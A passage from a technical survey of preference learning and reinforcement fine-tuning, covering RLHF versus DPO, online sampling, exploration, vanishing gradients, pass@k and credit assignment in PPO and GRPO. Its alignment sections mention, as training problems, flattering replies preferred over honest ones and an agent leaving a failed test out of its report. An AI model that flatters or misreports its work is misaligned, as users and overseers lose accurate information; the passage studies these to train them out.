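This is largest when π equals π̂, so RL returns the policy that direct training already found. In the business-plan example, if 73% of people prefer the honest reply, direct training produces a policy that is honest 73% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 1 point, and RL with the entropy bonus turns that gap back into 73%.

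The version with a reference model, which makes RLHF equivalent to DPO, also requires that the policy network can represent the best-fitting policies among all possible ones. Both versions assume perfect optimisation, but they hold regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

They also analyze SPIN, a method that treats an example answer as preferred and the model's own sample as rejected. With a linear version of its loss, the average update is exactly the SFT update. The samples contribute nothing on average because SPIN treats them all as equally bad, and a policy gradient with the same score for every answer averages to zero. Sampling therefore helps only if the method has some way to tell the samples apart.

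### The gap in practice

To see whether the equivalence holds for real models, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise forum posts. They used the DPO loss throughout, so that a difference in loss could not explain the results. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones, with the following win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*:

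| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting SFT model and the same number of gradient steps, online DPO scored about six points higher at both sizes. In a separate test that varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to disappear with unlimited comparisons, so they infer that the available data fall far short of what direct training needs.

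The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before each round of training, and the training used no policy gradient. The experiment therefore tests the value of combining a reward model with fresh samples, rather than that of any particular RL algorithm.

### Explanations that fall short

Feedback on a model's own answers may be more useful than feedback on other answers. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old data, and that one could in principle compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. So sampling isn't logically necessary, but it could still help an optimiser with limited computing power.

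Extra samples might make the search easier even if they are redundant, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. In a test of a version of this idea, nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT model 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model 65.2%. Online DPO still did better, so varied data can't be the whole explanation.

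These numbers also suggest that on-policy data matter more than Swamy and colleagues allow. The advantage of online DPO from the same starting point shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0 when the offline pairs also came from the SFT model. The larger gain appeared only when the improved policy wrote new summaries. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results.

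Another possible explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers than DPO's implicit reward does. The experiments support this, but reward models also did better on familiar answers, which a full explanation has to account for. On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward.

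### A judge may be easier to learn than a writer

Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than completing one. Computer scientists call this a generation-verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues argue that it explains their results. In their view, the comparisons contain enough information to learn a fairly simple judge of summaries, but not enough to learn directly how to write them.

A policy is more complicated than a judge because it has to choose each token before it knows how the answer will end. Summing the ideal policy's formula over all possible endings shows what it must learn:

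$$\pi_\star(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

The average is over the reference model's possible completions after token t. Suppose a reply to the business plan scores 1 if it mentions the flaw and 0 otherwise, and the reference model mentions the flaw 80% of the time after opening with "However" but only 10% of the time after "Great". With β = 1, the averages are about 2.37 and 1.17, so the ideal policy should roughly double the odds of "However" relative to "Great". The judge only has to recognise whether a finished reply mentions the flaw, but the policy also has to learn how likely each opening, and each later token, is to lead to such a reply.

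This alone doesn't explain why the reward model needs less data. If the reward model and the policy network can represent equivalent sets of functions, training has to search as many possible reward models as policies. Swamy and colleagues add the assumption that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Training then finds a simple reward model, and RL returns only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. They prove that direct training would give the same result if it could search only those policies, provided the policy network can represent them. But they know of no practical way to limit the search this way other than training a reward model and optimising against it.

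One experiment gives evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. It used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of equal size. A much larger reward model brought no clear improvement, but making the policy larger did help.

They then tried to remove the gap in difficulty between writing and judging. In one test the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. Another test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference that the model never sees. This makes judging as hard as writing, because anyone who knew the reference could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354, while a second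 pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

Both results fit the account, but other explanations predict them too. A dataset can cover a much larger share of the plausible two-word summaries than of the full-length ones, so offline training should have less trouble with the two-word summaries. And a reward model without access to the reference will predict ROUGE-L poorly, so online training should gain little regardless of why reward models usually help.

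### Judging without being able to generate

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim that a model trained with DPO must learn to generate good responses to tell them from bad ones. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph. Only the preferred route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but thought to be hard to find. The policy's implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the policy generated no correct cycles, even for graphs from its training data.

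They also proved that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model finds a right answer once in a trillion attempts, the implicit reward can score every right answer above every wrong one while the trained policy still produces a right answer at most about once in 45 million attempts.

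Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on specific tokens. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, so raising the score of one answer tends to raise the scores of others with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, and raising it for one wording can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it. In tests on six models, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but matched or beat them when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

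This disagreement is about why separate reward models judge better. The Hamiltonian experiment shows that learning to judge can be easy even for a policy, which contradicts the explanation Swamy and colleagues give for the difference in likelihoods. Their broader claim that a simple judge can guide training towards better policies could still be true, because a policy that ranks cycles correctly but never produces one is of little use.

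### Coverage

Sampling can also help by revealing what the policy has learned to produce, which requires no new information about people. DPO training includes no such check. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, derived guarantees that show how much this matters. Let J be the RLHF objective computed with people's true scores, and ε the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. For both methods,

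$$J(\pi_\star) - J(\pi) = O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where C limits how many times more likely an answer can be under a policy than under the reference model. For DPO, the limit has to hold for every policy the network can represent, a condition called global coverage. For RLHF, it only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This second C is never larger and can be much smaller.

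Song and colleagues show that DPO can give probability to an answer absent from the data even when the implicit rewards are almost exactly right. Suppose the reference model gives all its probability to two answers, and the implicit reward of each is too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, their combined probability under the policy is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% can go to a third answer that the reference model never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

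This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, which holds whatever the data cover but requires the reward model and the policy to represent the same set of rewards. Here the sets differ because Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range, as they do when developers clip or normalise them, but place no such limit on DPO's implicit rewards. If a reward model could give an unseen answer an unlimited score, RLHF could fail in the same way.

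Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the human comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples, which nobody labels or scores. In summarisation tests, the win rate rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. These gains came from sampling without a separate judge, so the judge can't be the only source of the online advantage. But HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Swamy and colleagues point out that SimPO performs well without a reference model, so better control of the KL divergence is probably only part of the explanation.

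### When one of the networks is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO without assuming that both networks can represent what they need to learn. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward network can represent people's true scores but the policy network can't represent the ideal policy, RLHF is at least as good as DPO. RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent, whereas DPO may find a worse one because it selects the policy that best explains the comparisons, not the one with the highest score. Sampling new pairs for DPO doesn't necessarily fix this. If the policy network is adequate but the reward network isn't, DPO is at least as good as RLHF, because RLHF optimises a distorted score. If both are inadequate, either method can do better.

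The experiments on these cases used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and data about safe answers. RLHF did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, while online DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen. The models are small and the limits on them are artificial, but the results show that training a reward model first is not always the better choice.

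Even when both networks are adequate, a reward model can learn more accurately than DPO from limited data. Suppose people's scores depend on only k of d features. In a simplified task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues show that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 69, compared with a d of 1,000. DPO doesn't benefit from having so few relevant features because its token probabilities also depend on how the reference model would finish each answer. But the faster rate requires a search for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes impractical. Their bound for a practical method is weaker and doesn't establish an advantage at the large sample sizes where their lower bound on DPO's error applies.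 In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, though, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

### A separate judge without sampling

If the reward model accounts for the whole advantage, giving DPO a reward model should close the gap. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses it to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer in the same dataset, without generating new answers. If the dataset records only that one person preferred answer A, but the reward model estimates that 60% of people would, DP3O mixes the two into a softer target for the DPO loss.

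The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using labels from a larger reward model in place of human labels. Iterative DPO, the sampling method in the comparison, ran for three rounds, and in each round a reward model trained on the same data ranked new answers. The table shows average win rates against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers, first with the original labels and then with some flipped at random.

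| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with unflipped labels it closed only about half of the gap. The separate judge therefore helps even without sampling. Fresh answers probably account for some of the other half, although soft labels may also transfer the judge's knowledge imperfectly. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for DPO. With larger models, it beat DPO on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by only 2.5 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

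Another of their tests suggests why the separate reward model learns better. When they flipped preference labels at random, a policy could memorise them through its implicit reward, but a reward model built on the same network could not. A reward model's final layer produces one number for the whole answer, while a policy's produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, so the policy has far more ways to fit noise.

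Sampling helps when the reward model is accurate, but the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes. When 45% of the labels were flipped, the reward model was often wrong, and three rounds of training on its choices left the policy far worse than DPO.

### Is good conduct easier to judge than to produce?

Swamy and colleagues conclude that developers should use scarce human comparisons to train a judge when judging is easier than writing. They expect the advantage of doing so to grow for long conversations and for agents that carry out many steps. However, their experiments cover only summaries, and alignment also concerns honesty, restraint and the handling of dangerous requests.

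Some of this conduct is easy to judge, such as whether a reply is insulting or gives instructions for making a weapon. Honesty is harder to judge. Checking whether a reply mentions the flaw in the business plan takes seconds if the labeller has already found it, but finding it takes the same analysis as writing a good answer, and a labeller who hasn't done that may prefer the flattering reply. The same problem arises when an agent reports on a week of work and leaves out a failed test. As with ROUGE-L, the right score depends on something the judge can't see, so a reward model has no obvious advantage.

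A simple judge can also be wrong because people's standards are complex. Suppose a third of labellers rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, so every Bradley–Terry reward model will misrepresent them. DPO makes the same assumption about preferences, so it has the same problem.

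Before choosing a method, developers could check for a gap in each area of conduct, much as Swamy and colleagues did for summaries. They would train reward models of several sizes on labels from people who had time to investigate each answer. If a small model predicts those labels as well as a large one, the conduct is probably simple to judge, and sampling against a reward model is a sensible use of the data. If accuracy keeps rising with size, or stays low at every size, the case for sampling is much weaker.

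## What can exploration find, and what can it not?

Even an accurate judge can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, and exploration determines which answers those are. The simplest kind of exploration is ordinary sampling, where the policy writes several answers to a prompt and some are better than others. Developers can also raise the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, or add an entropy bonus. A more deliberate method is to give the policy a bonus for unfamiliar answers.

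### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary sampling, which it calls "passive exploration", can fail. In the version of online DPO it analyses, each round adds one newly labelled pair of the current policy's answers. Even with only two possible answers, the reference model can give the better one so little probability that online DPO may not find it for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. On-policy data don't help here because the policy keeps producing the worse answer.

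Their method, XPO, takes one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It also adds a term to the DPO loss, summed over all pairs so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i\mid x_i)$$

Here the ỹ are the reference model's answers, and α sets the size of the bonus. Lowering the new term makes those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. In the business-plan example, comparing two identical flattering replies gives DPO no training signal. The bonus still moves probability towards the honest reply, until the policy generates it and a labeller can judge it. If labellers dislike what the policy finds, their comparisons make it less likely again.

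The number of rounds guaranteed to be enough to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as C log|Π| / ε², where |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. C is similar to the coverage coefficient in the χPO guarantee, but it compares policies with the best possible mix of training answers instead of the reference model. If there are only two possible replies, an even mix of them makes C at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference model is honest.

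The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal policy, and that training fully minimises a loss that may have many local minima. C can also be enormous for long answers, and the method needs informative labels for new answers, which a reward model trained only on familiar ones may not provide. In a three-round test with Llama-3-8B, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% without the bonus. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can move such scores by 3 to 4 points, so this is only weak evidence that the bonus helps in practice.

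### When every sample scores alike

Exploration also fails when the policy writes many different answers that all get the same score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt x,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; c\,\sigma_r(x)^{2/3}$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores across the model's own answers, and c depends on the network and the answer length. The average score does not appear in the bound. A model could write a thousand differently worded flattering replies, and the gradient would still be close to zero.

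Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. The researchers built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. RL still barely improved the model on inputs where every label it was likely to choose had the same low score, while SFT learned those inputs quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that RL's training time grows at least as fast as 1/σ_r², and SFT's no faster than log(1/σ_r), where σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores. If scores are 0 or 1, a drop in success rate from 20% to 0.1% multiplies 1/σ_r² by about 160 and log(1/σ_r) by less than 4.

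They then tried the usual remedies on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, with a small model, T5-base:

| Training | Test reward |
|---|---|
| RL, default settings | 0.116 |
| RL, temperature 1.5 | 0.118 |
| RL, temperature 2.5 | 0.088 |
| RL, small entropy bonus | 0.113 |
| RL, large entropy bonus | 0.013 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.544 |

Extra randomness hardly helped because it spreads over a vast number of token sequences, few of which answer the question. A short round of SFT did help. After SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual steps, RL reached 96% of the training reward it achieved after full SFT.

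The reward model can cause the same problem. Suppose it scores an honest reply 0.51, a flattering one 0.50 and an insulting one 0. It ranks all three correctly, but a policy that never insults anyone gets almost no signal. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the useful gap just as small relative to the others. Razin, Wang and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), using a strong reward model in place of human judgement. They made a version of that model that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The policy improved more slowly when trained on this perfectly accurate version than when trained on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its own answer pairs correctly.

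Accuracy still matters, because longer training on a flawed reward model can eventually make answers worse. The best predictor of early improvement combined accuracy with the variance of the scores. That variance depends on the policy, and different language models learned best from different reward models. Developers therefore can't choose a reward model from an accuracy ranking alone.

Another approach is to change the reward so that it does not vanish for rare answers. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) scored a model's written reasoning by how likely it made a known reference answer. When they used the probability itself, learning stalled on long answers, whose exact wording is always extremely improbable. Using the log-probability avoided the stall and gave results similar to SFT. This is expected, since its gradient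 includes an SFT term for the reference answer, so the model learns from an example.

### Does RL create abilities or sharpen them?

RL may never teach a model anything new if it can only reinforce answers the model already samples. Researchers test this on mathematics and code with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. An answer the model gives with probability p appears among k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, that is 0.1% at k = 1 but 64% at k = 1,024. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems it can solve at all.

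Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with verifiable rewards had higher pass@k than their starting models at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and for 24 of them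 at least one solution used valid reasoning. Raising the RL model's temperature recovered only part of the loss. Distillation, here SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k at every k.

The main reply came from ProRL, a recipe that continues RL for much longer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL produced solutions absent from the starting model, and suggests a way to reconcile the two results. In artificial reasoning tasks, RL extended what a model could do if SFT had first taught it the separate basic skills, because RL could then learn to combine them.

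*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. It divided each gain in pass@1 into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, minus the loss on problems that the starting model solved but the RL model got wrong in all eight attempts, was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. In the main analysis, the ProRL model's whole gain on physics came from finishing within the token limit. But the starting models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, which may have left RL less to add.

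Other results from 2026 mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely token, solved only after RL. Before RL, the model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop of only one problem in thirty.

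The clearest exception is *AuXSpec* (2026), which used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. With 256 attempts at each problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. The gap was still narrowing, so more attempts might close it, but the SFT model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the RL model did in its first eight.

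The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL after SFT raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both.

Creating a new ability and sharpening an existing one differ only by degree, because a softmax gives every answer some probability. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two would count as sharpening, yet users would see a new ability. The evidence shows that in most released models of up to 32 billion parameters, RL mainly increases how often the model succeeds in ways that were already fairly easy for it to reach, but it does not show what longer or larger training runs can find.

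### How training narrows the range of answers

Developers noticed the loss of variety in chat models before they trained models to reason. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF produced less varied answers than SFT. SFT also affects variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in whole answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

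Policy gradients can narrow the range of answers a model gives, even when several are equally good. Suppose a model gives one honest phrasing 30% of the time, another 10%, and flatters otherwise. If both honest phrasings score 1 and flattery scores 0, the average score is 0.4. The expected gradient on each phrasing's logit is its probability times its advantage over that average, which is 0.18 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the more common phrasing gains faster. Once flattery has disappeared, every remaining answer scores 1, and the reward does nothing to restore the rarer phrasing's share.

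In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that this process can eventually destroy accuracy. They define a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities training updates tend to raise or lower together. In their tests, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods. They prove, under certain assumptions, that common policy-gradient methods concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per prompt, and that high accuracy across varied problems needs more strategies than that. In their experiments with two model families and five training recipes, accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly.

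Two of those recipes included a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Such a penalty can't always prevent the collapse, because the ideal policy still favours strategies with slightly higher rewards. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, scoring 0.05 more than another strategy multiplies a strategy's relative odds by about 148.

The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and balances how fast each method improves. It beat the other recipes by up to 13.4 points. But another language model wrote the method prompts, so some of the gain may come from their hints rather than from preserving a variety of methods.

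### Which conduct needs examples first

For conduct, pass@1 usually matters more than pass@k, because a user receives one reply and can't choose the honest one from 256. If a model admits uncertainty in 40% of the cases where it should, raising that to 95% is an improvement, even if RL teaches it no new way to admit it. Losing variety does more harm when good conduct depends on context, because a model that has learned only one way to refuse may use it with both a frightened teenager and a safety researcher.

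Before starting RL, developers can sample the model on realistic prompts and count how often the desired behaviour appears. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that a starting model's pass@k on mathematics tended to predict its score after RL, and the same check seems sensible for conduct. If a behaviour appears in 5% of samples, about a third of eight-sample batches will include it at least once. If it appears in 1%, about one batch in thirteen will.

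Chat models probably already show many good behaviours often enough for training to reinforce them directly. These include being polite, asking clarifying questions, pointing out obvious flaws, and refusing plainly dangerous requests. The chat models in the earlier DPO experiment already refused such requests about three quarters of the time. Rarer behaviours are likely to need demonstrations. For example, an agent may almost never volunteer that it deleted the wrong file an hour ago, or stop a nearly finished task because it notices that it lacks permission. It also can't discover by chance a reporting procedure that its developer has just invented.

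If a model produces a behaviour only 0.1% of the time, a small set of examples can raise the rate to perhaps 5%, after which RL can make the behaviour reliable. The examples need to show the behaviour itself. In a small experiment, Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model hints about physics problems it almost never solved. None clearly did better than plain RL on new problems without hints. The reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a correct solution to it.

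The same arithmetic limits how well RL removes rare harmful behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of batches of eight contain only harmless answers, and a penalty for harm has no effect on those batches. Yet a million such requests would produce about a thousand harmful answers. Developers have to find prompts that provoke the behaviour more often, or supply bad answers from elsewhere and train against them with a pairwise loss. Exploration bonuses could help with the search, but an agent rewarded for trying unfamiliar actions should do so only where its mistakes can't cause damage.

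## How does one score tell a model which tokens to change?

Once a policy has found a good answer, training still has to work out what made it good. Suppose a model writes a 200-token reply to the business plan that opens with a greeting, points out the flaw and closes politely. The reply scores 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so the policy-gradient update is

$$(1-0.5)\sum_{t=1}^{200}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

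Every token gets the same weight of 0.5, so the update reinforces the greeting as much as the words that name the flaw. This is the credit-assignment problem, in which a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it.

### Why the greeting averages out

Suppose the model starts replies with "Hello" and "Hi" equally often, and the choice has no effect on the score. Half of all replies score 1 and half score 0. Training on a reply that starts with "Hello" raises that word's logit by 0.25 if the reply scored 1 and lowers it by 0.25 if it scored 0. Both happen equally often, so the changes cancel over many samples.

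This works for any token that doesn't affect the score. The average score minus the baseline is then some constant c, whichever token a the model picks, and the expected gradient is

$$c\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a) \;=\; c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a) \;=\; 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The same identity explains why subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

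The number of samples needed for the noise to cancel depends on how much the choice of word changes the success rate. In the earlier example, the model mentions the flaw 80% of the time after "However" and 10% of the time after "Great". If it chooses the two openings equally often, four samples are enough for the average update to be about two standard errors from zero. If a choice of word changes the success rate by only two percentage points, reaching the same level takes about 10,000 samples.

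The tokens also share parameters, so noise from the irrelevant ones disturbs the update for those that matter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, estimates that the variance of the whole gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions that share a score. If only one action in 100 matters, detecting its effect takes roughly 100 times as many samples as it would if that action were the only one.

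### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline for REINFORCE is a running average of all past scores. It removes some noise but doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. Suppose the running average is 0.5 and the model succeeds on an easy prompt 90% of the time. The average squared difference between score and baseline is then 0.25, compared with 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9, so the gradient has nearly three times as much variance as necessary.

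REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. The policy writes k answers, and each answer's score is compared with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The result, A, is called the advantage. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3 each. As Lambert explains, leaving out an answer's own score makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the gradient unbiased. The drawback is that the model has to generate several answers to each prompt.

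Both methods give every token in an answer the same credit, without assuming which tokens deserve it, and rely on averaging to identify them.

PPO tries to give each token its own credit. It trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the final score from the text so far. Let V_t be the prediction before token t. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the simplest form of the token's credit is the change in the prediction:

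$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

In the example above, the predicted chance of mentioning the flaw is 45% before the model chooses between "However" and "Great". Choosing "However" raises it to 80%, for a credit of +0.35, and choosing "Great" lowers it to 10%, for a credit of −0.35. A greeting that doesn't change the prediction gets zero credit. After the last token, the actual score replaces the prediction, so the credits in an answer add up to its score minus the first prediction.

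The scheme depends on accurate predictions, so PPO usually blends in later changes as well:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, the credit is the immediate change, which has little noise but is biased by errors in the value network. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to the final score minus V_t, which is noisier but not biased by those errors.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. A token stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio has risen too far if its advantage is positive, or fallen too far if its advantage is negative, typically by 20%.

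GRPO, introduced by the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, keeps this clipping but drops the value network. Its baseline for each answer is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, including the one being evaluated. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. These are the leave-one-out advantages multiplied by 3/4, so including the answer's own score changes only the size of the update.

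Two other features of the original GRPO matter more. It divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives extra weight to prompts where the model nearly always or nearly never succeeds. It also divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. Each token in a failed 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 100-token answer, so training does less to discourage long failures. Lanchantin and colleagues left out the division by length because earlier work had shown that it can bias training. They also point out that the proof behind PPO's probability ratios relies on a separate advantage for each step. GRPO has only one per answer, so the proof doesn't apply when GRPO trains on answers from a slightly older version of the model.

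| Method | Baseline | Credit within an answer |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average of past scores | Same for every token |
| Leave-one-out | Average score of the other answers to the prompt | Same for every token |
| PPO | Value network's prediction at each token | Different for each token |
| GRPO | Average score of the whole group | Same for every token |

### Does the value network earn its place?

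For a policy with 7 billion parameters, PPO's extra value network and its training state take up 112 gigabytes of memory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists lower memory use as the advantage of REINFORCE and leave-one-out over PPO.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether assigning credit to separate tokens was worthwhile in RLHF in *Back to Basics*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on forum summaries and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference answers. The most direct test compares REINFORCE, which treats the whole reply as one action, with a version that uses a learned baseline at each token. The learned baseline brought no benefit. On summaries, the win rate was 70.7% for REINFORCE and 70.4% for the version with the baseline. On conversations, the corresponding rates were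 37.9% and 36.4% with Pythia, and 55.3% and 52.3% with Llama.

In PPO experiments, reward fell steadily as λ was lowered from 1 towards 0, so relying more on the value network made training worse. The proposed explanation is that after pretraining and SFT, only a few tokens are likely at each step, so the gradient is already less noisy than in classic RL, where policies start out random.

PPO won only 32.0% of the Llama comparisons, against 64.1% for leave-one-out with four samples. That gap is poor evidence about credit assignment, because the lengths of the replies suggest that something else went wrong in the PPO run. The PPO model's replies averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for leave-one-out.

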